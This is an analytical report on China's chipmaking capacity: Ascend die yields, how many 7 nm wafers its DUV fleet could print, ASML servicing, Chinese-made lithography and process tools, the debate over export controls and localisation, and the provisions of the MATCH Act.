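A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger Ascend dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 21 of the larger dies or 64 of the smaller ones would work, so the smaller design gives about 80% more working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei changed the design. TSMC made many of the dies in the 910C, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also describes joining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields.

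The model also helps explain why SMIC has used much of its advanced capacity for phone processors, which Patel and colleagues regard as better business while yields are poor. It shows that a yield figure means little without a die size. A 20% yield implies 1.6 defects per square centimetre on a phone processor, which would be very poor, but only 0.24 defects per square centimetre on a large Ascend die.

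Real yields are often somewhat better than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster on the same few dies and designers can switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. But SMIC's transistor density is low, so a design with the same number of transistors needs about twice the area that it would at TSMC. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, doubling a die from 400 to 800 square millimetres would cut its yield from 45% to 20%.

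### How many wafers the machines could print

China bought much of its fleet of immersion machines while governments were deciding what to restrict. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped exports to China of ASML's three most advanced immersion models. The US government required licences for an older model, the NXT:1980i, but only for sales to a select group of advanced factories. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The orders were purportedly for factories that make older chips, but the machine can also print 7 nm chips. Sales data the committee obtained from the toolmakers show that China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

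The American Enterprise Institute bases its estimate on purchases in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, and 70% of them is about 90. The Institute gives their speed as 275–330 wafers an hour. At that rate, a machine running nonstop would make 2.4–2.9 million passes a year, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. The Institute concludes that these 90 machines could support "several million" 7 nm wafers a year even with very poor yields.

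That estimate is close to the theoretical maximum. Ninety machines, each making 2.4 million passes a year, would make 216 million passes, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes each. Three adjustments lower that number.

Machines stop for repairs, calibration and test wafers, and sometimes wait for wafers from other tools. At 70% of rated speed, the figure used in the earlier EUV estimate, each machine can make 1.68 million passes. Each wafer may also need more than 80 passes. If the repeat exposures of a dozen critical layers are added to the 80 steps, the total is 92–116, so 100 is a reasonable round number. This is a cautious assumption, because cheaper dry machines can print the coarsest layers, and the number of immersion passes may be closer to 50.

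The share of machine time spent on older chips is the hardest to estimate, because 28 nm chips also need immersion machines for some layers and nobody has published a breakdown. Advanced wafers make up about 4% of SMIC's total capacity based on Nikkei's figure, or 12% based on the estimate by Patel and colleagues for 2026. Their share of immersion time must be higher, since each advanced wafer needs many more passes than a wafer of older chips. The last row of the table uses an assumed share of one quarter.

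| Assumption added at each step | 7 nm wafers a year | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed all year, 80 passes per wafer | 2.7 million | 225,000 |
| 70% of rated speed | 1.9 million | 158,000 |
| 100 passes per wafer | 1.5 million | 126,000 |
| One quarter of machine time for 7 nm | 380,000 | 32,000 |

The final figure is about a seventh of the first, yet it falls between the two published estimates of what China's whole fleet produces. That fleet is much larger than 90 machines. Low and colleagues count about 180 DUV imports from 2021 to 2024, and the Institute refers to several hundred machines.

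At 1.68 million passes a year per machine and 100 passes per wafer, producing 20,000 wafers a month would take about 14 machines. Nikkei's target of 100,000 would take about 71, fewer than China bought in 2024. The Institute's number is therefore too high as a forecast, but it is right that China has enough immersion machines to expand 7 nm production several times over, if the government or the foundries are willing to move them from older chips. This calculation leaves out the other tools that multi-patterning needs, and a shortage of those could stop the expansion first.

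The Institute also expects the fleet to meet Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, that would take about 6,300 wafers a month for the larger Ascend dies or 2,100 for the smaller ones, both well within even Nikkei's figure. At 0.5 defects, the larger dies would need 46,000 wafers a month and the smaller ones 6,900. So a high defect rate on large dies could exhaust SMIC's capacity, even though a shortage of machines would not. Patel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about SMIC and argue that memory limits Huawei more than logic does.

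### Parts and upkeep

A lithography machine wears out in ways its owner cannot easily repair. The electrodes in its laser erode with every pulse. Ultraviolet light slowly damages the lenses, and the parts that hold the wafer and the film of water wear down. Engineers also have to recalibrate the machine to keep it aligned. Wear and misalignment matter more for multi-patterning than for ordinary production. A machine that has drifted by a few nanometres may still print good 28 nm chips when it can no longer print the critical layers of a 7 nm chip.

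ASML does much of the maintenance of its machines in China itself and has a repair centre in Beijing. The American Enterprise Institute writes that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, citing *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to TrendForce, sources for that paper thought the machines would degrade sharply within a year without ASML's routine service. Tom's Hardware notes that China makes all its advanced chips on installed ASML machines. These are the reasons behind proposals in the US Congress to ban servicing.

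The one-year figure is uncertain because no government has cut off a fleet of this size, and Chinese factories have started to find help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a *Financial Times* report that the factories obtain wafer stages, optical parts and sensors through secondary channels and hire independent engineers to install them. Factories could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running, and they would have many to strip if 7 nm production really occupies only a few dozen of several hundred machines. A servicing ban would probably hurt yield and alignment early on but take longer than a year to stop production, unless the part that fails is one that only ASML can supply and that wears out at about the same rate on every machine.

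US controls already affect some of this work. The House Select Committee found that in 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for several US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. The US had approved none of the applications the committee saw by the time of its review. But ASML can send most parts from the Netherlands without US permission, so refusals would not end its service in China.

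### Chinese-made immersion machines

The Chinese government has tried to build its own DUV machines since at least 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) began work, but for two decades the results were poor. SMEE completed a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but never sold it commercially, and most of its successful products are used in packaging plants. An official 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025.

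Yuliangsheng, a younger company affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, has moved faster. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine. In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, was leading a larger effort that had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

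Reuters' source said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. A day later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. In validation, a chipmaker runs test wafers to find out whether the machine is good enough for production. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase said the qualities that matter at this stage are yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. These are hard to judge from the number of machines delivered.

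ASML's history supports their caution. Its immersion machines reached their present numerical aperture of 1.35 in 2007, so the company has since improved their alignment and speed instead of their resolution. Low and colleagues place Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype at about the level of ASML's 2007 machines. ASML then took eight years to ship the NXT:1980Di, which could print 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, and TSMC started 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, a Chinese machine would reach 7 nm between 2033 and 2036.

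Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS are more optimistic, and expected high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, TrendForce reported in September 2026. The two forecasts refer to different events, because a machine can be good enough for mass production at 28 nm long before it can align four exposures for a 7 nm layer. Still, the dates from Low and colleagues look somewhat late for two reasons. They wrote before the news about Aishengna, and part of the eight-year wait in their comparison with ASML reflects customers' plans rather than engineering difficulty, since ASML's customers had no use for 7 nm machines in 2010. Chinese engineers also have hundreds of ASML machines to study, and a customer, SMIC, that already knows how to make 7 nm chips. The early 2030s seem a reasonable guess for the first large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese machines.

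Domestic machines could be useful before then, because a factory can assign them to coarser layers and reserve its ASML machines for the critical ones. Twenty machines at half the effective speed of ASML's would supply about 17 million passes a year, as many as ten ASML machines. China does not need the extra capacity much while its existing fleet works. It would matter much more if foreign governments stopped the servicing, since moving coarse layers to Chinese machines would reduce wear on ASML machines that China could no longer replace.

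## Etching, deposition and inspection tools

China has enough immersion lithography machines to expand its 7 nm production, but multi-patterning also takes more etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools. American and Japanese companies lead in most of these tools, though Chinese toolmakers have advanced much faster in them than in lithography. Critics of export controls cite the Chinese companies' growth as evidence that the controls have backfired.

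### What the tools do

An etching tool removes material through the openings in a mask. The wafer sits in a vacuum chamber on an electrostatic chuck, a plate that grips it with electric charge. Radio-frequency power turns a gas into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive fragments. The fragments attack the film chemically in every direction, while an electric field drives the ions straight down, so the hole deepens much faster than it widens. To stop the etch at the right layer, engineers choose gases that attack the film faster than the material below it. Selectivity is the ratio of the two speeds. At a selectivity of 20, running the tool long enough to etch an extra 10 nm of film removes only 0.5 nm of the layer below.

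The deep holes in memory chips are among the hardest features to etch. Makers of NAND flash, the memory in storage drives, etch holes through stacks of more than 300 layers. In a hole 10 micrometres deep and 100 nm wide, an ion travelling half a degree off vertical would drift 87 nm sideways on its way down, so many such ions hit a wall before they reach the bottom. The tool needs very stable power to keep the ions' paths straight, and it must also move fresh gas into the hole and waste gas out. Makers of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, etch similarly narrow holes for the capacitors that store the data.

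Atomic layer deposition builds a film in cycles. The tool lets in a gas whose molecules bind to the surface until every site is full, then pumps out the rest. A second gas reacts with that layer and prepares the surface for the next cycle. Each reaction stops by itself, so the film is equally thick on flat surfaces and on the walls of a deep hole. Self-aligned multi-patterning depends on this evenness. A typical cycle adds about 0.1 nm, so a 2 nm film takes around 20 cycles. For thicker films, chipmakers use faster methods. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react on the wafer continuously, and in physical vapour deposition, atoms leave a solid target and settle on the wafer.

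Ion implanters fire charged atoms of elements such as boron or arsenic into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. A magnet bends the beam so that only ions of the right mass get through. The ions' energy determines how deep they go, and both energy and dose must be the same across the wafer.

Cleaning tools wash off particles and residues with chemicals and very pure water. Cleaning the most advanced chips is also difficult, because their finest structures can collapse as the liquid dries. But cleaning tools do not define the shape of a transistor, and a factory can try a new supplier on less sensitive steps at little risk.

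Inspection tools search for defects, and metrology tools measure dimensions such as line width and film thickness. Inspection is hard because tools must pick out tiny details quickly. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, or 28 trillion pixels if each pixel is 50 nm wide. To scan them all in an hour, an optical tool must process almost 8 billion pixels a second. An electron beam can resolve much smaller details, but a single beam scanning 100 million 5 nm pixels a second would take nearly 11 months to cover one wafer. Factories therefore use electron beams on small samples.

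The signal also fades quickly as defects shrink. A very small particle scatters light in proportion to the sixth power of its diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters only a sixty-fourth as much. Software then has to distinguish this faint signal from the chip's own pattern. Established suppliers have developed their software over decades with data from leading factories, which a newcomer cannot easily get.

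### Who sells them

Applied Materials makes tools for most steps except lithography. Lam Research specialises in etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam in much of its range and also makes the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. Older figures in ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which appear to predate the 2022 controls, show how concentrated deposition was:

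| Deposition or heating tool | Leading firms | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Electrochemical coating | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 100% |
| Physical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, KLA | 92% |
| Plasma CVD | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 91% |
| Rapid thermal processing | Applied Materials, Mattson, Veeco | 90% |
| Tube-based diffusion and deposition | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron | 84% |
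| High-temperature CVD | Applied Materials | 75% |

ETO counts all the firms in the table as American except Kokusai and Tokyo Electron, which are Japanese. But a Chinese state-backed investor has owned California-based Mattson since 2016.

McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress by a former US official, credits the five largest toolmakers with 100% of the market for advanced etching and deposition tools, and for all inspection and metrology tools. The second claim is too strong. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*, a market study, gives Chinese suppliers a small but real share of their home market for those tools:

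| Tool type | Chinese suppliers' share in China, 2025 | Examples of Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing and thinning | Over 30% | Hwatsing |
| Deposition | Over 30% | Naura, Piotech |
| Etching and cleaning | Over 30% | Naura, AMEC |
| Ion implantation, resist processing, inspection and metrology | About 12% | Kingsemi, Skyverse |
| Lithography | Under 5% | SMEE |

These averages cover tools that vary widely in difficulty. Analysts cited in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) put Chinese self-sufficiency in cleaning and photoresist removal at roughly 50%. Naura's etching tools are in use at 14 nm, but in late 2025 the company was only testing them on a 7 nm line at SMIC. Naura also supplies etching tools for memory chips with more than 300 layers, but YMTC, the country's main NAND maker, still depends on foreign tools for its advanced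 products, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

Naura is the largest Chinese toolmaker. It ranked fifth among the world's toolmakers by 2025 sales, up from eighth in 2022, and AMEC ranked thirteenth, according to fnnews (2026), citing Nikkei. Naura's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 31.5 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), up 15% on a year earlier, but it grew only 1.3% in the third quarter, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

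Naura's gross margin also fell, from 41.4% to 39.4%, which the company blamed on discounts for large customers, rising component costs and new products still in testing. Profits are currently a poor guide to the industry's health. AMEC's net profit rose 241% over the same nine months, but it included about 1.9 billion yuan in gains on shares in other companies. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 14–49% in the first half of 2026, mostly without improving their margins. One likely reason is that the market is crowded. An industry association official told Yicai Global that dozens of Chinese firms make much the same products (*China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, 2026).

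### The parts inside the tools

A Chinese etching tool may still contain many foreign parts. Its vacuum pumps and valves have to hold a precise pressure while corrosive gases flow through them. Its power supply has to deliver thousands of watts at radio frequency without fluctuating, and its gas controllers have to release tiny, repeatable doses. Inspection tools need high-quality lenses, light sources and stages that move the wafer accurately. Established suppliers include VAT of Switzerland for valves, Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan for pumps, and MKS and Advanced Energy of the United States for power supplies.

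Before the 2022 controls, CSET named access to components as one of five factors that would determine whether Chinese toolmakers caught up. Washington has since put most of these toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocks them from buying American parts. According to McGuire, Japan and the Netherlands restrict only components specially designed for the few tools they control throughout China. The United States and Japan are the two largest component suppliers, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors, so a Chinese firm that loses an American power supply can often buy a Japanese one. Congress is considering wider restrictions.

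Chipmakers also need components for tools already in use, because many parts wear out. According to Reuters, when Lam Research had to stop servicing some Chinese customers in 2023, Naura developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam's machines. Chucks are difficult to make, so this is a sign of real progress, but it does not show that Naura can replace every part of its own tools. In late 2026, Naura warned that shortages of some materials could delay its deliveries. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) describes component delivery as a constraint on the whole Chinese industry. Export controls may not be the cause, since toolmakers worldwide were competing for parts during a boom.

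### Did the controls speed up localisation?

The main objection to restricting these tools is that it gives China a reason to replace them and gives Chinese toolmakers a market for the replacements. Assessing this objection requires knowing what China was already doing. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese toolmakers to supply half of the process equipment for 90–32 nm chips by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm chips by 2025. The state's chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, bought into AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. These details come from Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts the Big Fund's three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, at about $100 billion in total for the whole chip industry.

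Chinese chipmakers were less enthusiastic than their government about using Chinese tools. A new tool needs years of feedback from the factories that use it, and CSET found that Chinese toolmakers struggled to find factories willing to provide it. Fear of American restrictions began to change this before the restrictions covered most buyers. In 2018 the United States cut off chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE, and the following year YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time, although no significant US controls applied to YMTC yet.

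Published estimates of the Chinese suppliers' share of their home market differ, partly because they measure different things. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* shows the share rising from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025 and forecasts 39% by 2030. van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, reports a Chinese industry association's figure of 35% for 2025, up ten percentage points in a year. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, explains that about 23% is the Chinese share of spending on new tools, while 35% is the share of tools installed, which counts a cleaning tool and an ASML scanner as one machine each.

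| Year | Chinese share of China's market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | House Select Committee |
| 2021 | 8% | Yole Group |
| 2023 | 9.6–15% | CSIS |
| 2023 | 14% | House Select Committee |
| 2025, by value of purchases | 23.2% | Yole Group |
| 2025, by tools installed | 35% | 이 |

The rise in the installed share from 25% to 35% is suspiciously large if it refers to all the machines in Chinese factories. If a year's new machines equalled a fifth of the existing stock, 85% of them would have had to be Chinese-made. The figure probably covers only recently installed machines. The spending figure is the better guide to foreign suppliers' losses.

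Foreign suppliers have so far lost market share in China, but not sales. Yole Group puts total spending on chipmaking tools in China at $30.0 billion for 2021 and $46.7 billion for 2025. Its market-share figures imply that Chinese suppliers' sales rose from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion, which was half of the total growth, while foreign suppliers' sales rose 30%, from $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion.

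The foreign companies' own accounts also show strong sales in China. The House committee found that the five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion there in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. By TrendForce's figures, China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's sales that year, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's and 36% of both Applied Materials' and ASML's. In fiscal 2025, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together still earned nearly $19 billion in China, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*.

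Allen thinks the most likely explanation for these sales is that Chinese buyers expected tighter rules and bought early, so the sales do not prove that they were indifferent to the controls. In mid-2024, executives at several toolmakers described customers with large stocks of uninstalled equipment. US export statistics alone make American toolmakers' loss of business in China look much larger than it was. The companies' sales in China rose from 1.6 times US equipment exports to China in 2021 to 3.1 times in 2024, because they shipped more from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

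Beijing has also begun requiring chipmakers that seek approval for new or larger factories to show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters in December 2025. The rule is unpublished, and officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they allow exceptions when supply is limited and for advanced production lines. Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that YMTC plans to go well beyond the minimum in its fourth factory.

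The rule applies even where foreign tools remain on sale, so the data would include localisation that no export ban had directly forced. Officials may have adopted the rule because they feared further export controls, which would make it an indirect result of the existing ones. But they might also have adopted it without any controls, to meet targets that are more than ten years old.

### Two readings from CSIS

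In a late 2024 paper that received funding from the RAND Corporation, Allen argues that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency and that lifting them would not end it. He points to solar cells and electric vehicles, industries that China came to lead without American controls to provoke it. He also found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

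He suggests that the restrictions of 2018–2020 made Chinese buyers and officials keener on domestic tools while American experts and component makers could still help. By 2022, enthusiasm was already near its peak, so the tighter rules mainly cut off that help. He acknowledges that stockpiling could also explain the slowdown, because factories with plenty of unused foreign machines have little need for Chinese ones. The data exclude Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be among the biggest spenders.

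CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, takes the opposite view. It argues that years of subsidies achieved little because chipmakers preferred better foreign tools, and that the controls changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. Its main evidence is that the Chinese share was only 10–15% before the tighter controls but rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. It adds that this exceeded the 30% target in Made in China 2025.

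Both comparisons are weaker than they look. The 35% appears to be the share of tools installed, while the earlier estimates of 10–15% refer to spending. The 30% target in the 2015 roadmap was for 20–14 nm process equipment, while most Chinese sales are for older chips. The share of spending almost tripled in four years, according to Yole Group, so the argument still holds, but with smaller numbers.

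*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich and also published by CSIS, finds that Chinese chipmakers are "designing out" American tools in favour of domestic and third-country ones. Applied Materials and the inspection company Onto Innovation, which both gain from looser controls, paid for the report. Its claim about third countries nevertheless has independent support. McGuire, who favours stricter controls, cites the House committee's finding that between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply. Their total revenue from China rose by only half.

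The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Shivakumar and his co-authors better explain what chipmakers buy. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC had hardly given Chinese toolmakers a chance until the 2023 restrictions left it no choice, and CSET had earlier identified this reluctance as an obstacle. Allen's account is better on what Chinese toolmakers can build, because they lost American parts and expertise at about the time they gained customers. The controls probably sped up the adoption of Chinese tools, especially for etching and deposition in older factories, but it is much less clear whether they sped up progress on the tools that are hardest to make.

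### Data that could settle it

National market shares cannot settle the dispute, because whether Chinese growth sped up depends on how it is measured. If the House committee's figures and Yole Group's are comparable, the Chinese share rose by 2.7 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2023 and by 4.6 points a year from 2023 to 2025. In relative terms, however, its growth slowed slightly, from 33% to 29% a year. A new industry often grows by a steady percentage for a while, so the later gains could have happened without any change in policy.

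The comparison is complicated by the lag between orders and recorded sales. Yicai reports that customers typically take 3–24 months to test a new tool before the maker can record the sale, and Piotech, a deposition specialist, says delivery takes 3–6 months. A Chinese tool ordered in October 2022, when the US imposed its broadest controls, might therefore appear in sales figures at any time from April 2023 to April 2025. The annual figures up to 2023 largely reflect decisions made before those controls. The figures for 2025 may also include the first effects of the 50% rule.

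Purchase records for individual factories would be much more informative. Chinese chipmakers publish some tenders, and researchers could use them to compare factories on the Entity List with unlisted ones that make similar chips and buy the same type of tool. If controls drive localisation, the listed factories should have switched to Chinese tools sooner and further. If industrial policy drives it, both groups should have switched at about the same rate, with a jump when the 50% rule began. The comparison would probably understate the effect of the controls, because unlisted factories also prepare for restrictions, as YMTC did in 2019.

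A listed factory that replaces an American etching tool with a Japanese one reduces its dependence on the United States but does not localise its supply. The tender data would have to distinguish foreign replacements from Chinese ones. Customs records of component imports would show how much the Chinese tools themselves rely on foreign parts.

For AI chips, the most useful measure would be how many steps in a 7 nm process have no Chinese tool that has passed a factory's tests. A production line needs every type of tool, so high Chinese market shares in cleaning and polishing cannot make up for a gap in inspection. McGuire estimated in 2025 that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no finer than 90 nm, which the industry reached in 2004. If that is still roughly right, foreign toolmakers could lose most of the market for older tools while their governments keep a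 chokepoint in the few tools that China cannot yet make.

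## The MATCH Act and the extension of tool restrictions to all of China

The American, Dutch and Japanese governments each decide which chipmaking tools their companies may sell to China, and many of their restrictions apply only to certain factories. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend the strictest of these restrictions to all of China and give the Dutch and Japanese governments a deadline to do the same. Congressional negotiators put a softened version into the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. Neither chamber had voted on that text by 9 December, so the act is not yet law.

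### How the controls grew

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for a few types of advanced tool going anywhere in China. It also required licences for almost any American item going to a factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory chips beyond certain thresholds. Americans needed permission to work at such factories, and within days US toolmakers pulled their engineers out of some of them, though Dutch and Japanese engineers could stay.

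In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington to adopt similar controls. The three governments published no text. That July, Japan added 23 types of tool to its list of exports that require a licence, without naming China. In September the Dutch government began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines and some deposition tools.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department went further, claiming the right to license older immersion machines, such as the NXT:1980i, shipped from the Netherlands to advanced Chinese factories if they contained any American parts. The usual threshold was 25% American content, which had prevented American officials from blocking SMIC's EUV order themselves in 2019. The department would drop its claim if the Dutch government controlled the machines itself, which it did in September 2024. Since then,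 ASML has applied to the Dutch government for these licences.

The United States took its last big step on 2 December 2024, when the Commerce Department put 140 organisations on the Entity List and controlled 24 more types of tool. Two new foreign direct product rules covered tools made abroad, but the department exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among other countries, and left them to write their own rules. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection tools to its controls in April 2025. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that Washington has repeatedly acted first and given the two allies time to catch up, and that Congress now thinks they have had enough time.

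### What the existing rules miss

A control on named companies or factories works only if officials know who is buying a tool and what the buyer will make with it. The December 2024 additions to the Entity List left out CXMT, China's main DRAM maker. A chipmaker can also order tools for a plant that makes older chips and then move them to a more advanced plant, a loophole the bill's sponsors emphasise in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. It may not have to move them, since the original plant can start making more advanced chips.

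The export controls have a second gap in components, because Chinese toolmakers can often replace American parts with Japanese ones. Servicing is another gap, because the 2022 limits on American engineers do not stop ASML from using other staff to maintain its machines in China.

### What the bill would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April. The original text is stricter than the later House version and shows most clearly what the sponsors wanted.

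The MATCH Act would require officials from the Commerce and State Departments to list the covered tools and components within 60 days of enactment. An item belongs on the list if the United States can claim jurisdiction over it and no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and others could be added.

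The bill puts some tools on the list in advance:

- all immersion DUV machines;
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through a stack of HBM;
- cryogenic etching tools, which cool the wafer in order to cut very deep holes;
- cobalt deposition tools;
- everything that already needs a licence for any destination in China.

The MATCH Act would cover immersion lithography machines "regardless of overlay". Overlay is how accurately a machine aligns one layer to another, and existing US rules use it to separate newer models from older ones. Removing that distinction would restrict sales of the NXT:1980i to every Chinese buyer.

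The largest change is the countrywide scope. Officials would have to refuse licences for covered tools going anywhere in China, including to a maker of 28 nm car chips with no link to SMIC or Huawei. The only exception is for foreign-owned factories that already exist, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

For some companies, the ban would cover everything over which the United States can claim jurisdiction, not just tools. It would apply to every site belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong, every Chinese toolmaker, and any firm that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. The banned items would include foreign products with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumably designed or made using American technology. Almost any device with a circuit board contains such a chip. A Japanese power supply for one of Naura's etching tools would therefore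 need a licence that officials would have to refuse, which would largely close the gap for components.

The bill defines servicing just as broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether provided remotely or in person. Officials would have to deny permission for all of these services at the covered sites.

The allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. American diplomats would start negotiating at once and brief Congress after 90 days. By the deadline, officials would have to certify that every allied country that makes covered tools has adopted such controls, or name those that have not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with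 the full extension.

If an ally did not align its controls with the American ones, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American controls to that country's exports. To do this, it could claim jurisdiction over the finished machines, restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with American parts, or both. The department would also have to forbid servicing at the covered sites. An ally that later adopted equivalent controls could get the American ones lifted, but they would return within 60 days of a finding that the ally had weakened its own. The act would expire after five years.

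### Three versions and a negotiated text

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. Its sponsors include the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim. In June Baumgartner filed a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House defence bill.

| Provision | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
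|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for covered tools | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence needed, denial | Licence needed, denial | Licence needed, no explicit policy of denial |
| Chinese output that would exempt a tool of comparable quality | "High volume" | 75% of demand in the countries of concern | "High volume" |
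| Chipmakers named | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US rules already restrict them |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

The Senate's 75% test would exempt very little, since Chinese firms fall well short of it even in cleaning tools. The Senate bill also sets a high standard for quality by requiring that chipmakers outside China be willing to choose the Chinese tool over the market leader's. It is more lenient in other ways. It describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best path, and officials must certify for each ally that they have exhausted diplomacy before they extend American controls. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could therefore delay the controls by saying that talks were continuing.

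Most of the softening in June concerns servicing. Under the amendment, officials could approve a repair visit, although one reporting clause requires them to review servicing applications "under the same standard", which may mean the same presumption of denial. Replacement parts are exports, and the amendment would still prohibit them for the key factories where an ally had not aligned, so an engineer might get permission to visit SMIC but not to bring a new laser component.

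The amendment no longer names immersion machines. It cites an entry in the US control list and removes one of that entry's parameters, probably the overlay limit, so the effect on lithography may be much the same. Officials would also have to review specific parts, such as electrostatic chucks, light sources and radio-frequency generators. To leave any of these parts off the list, officials would have to certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there.

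The extra time would let Chinese factories buy a useful part of what the act is meant to deny them. At its 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, China could buy 37 in 150 days and 74 in 300 days, the longest period the June version allows. Its reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month would require about 74. Half that number may be more realistic, since China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen a good deal since 2024, and deliveries also depend on ASML's order book.

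The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defence bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text five days later. In the House, the text is titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

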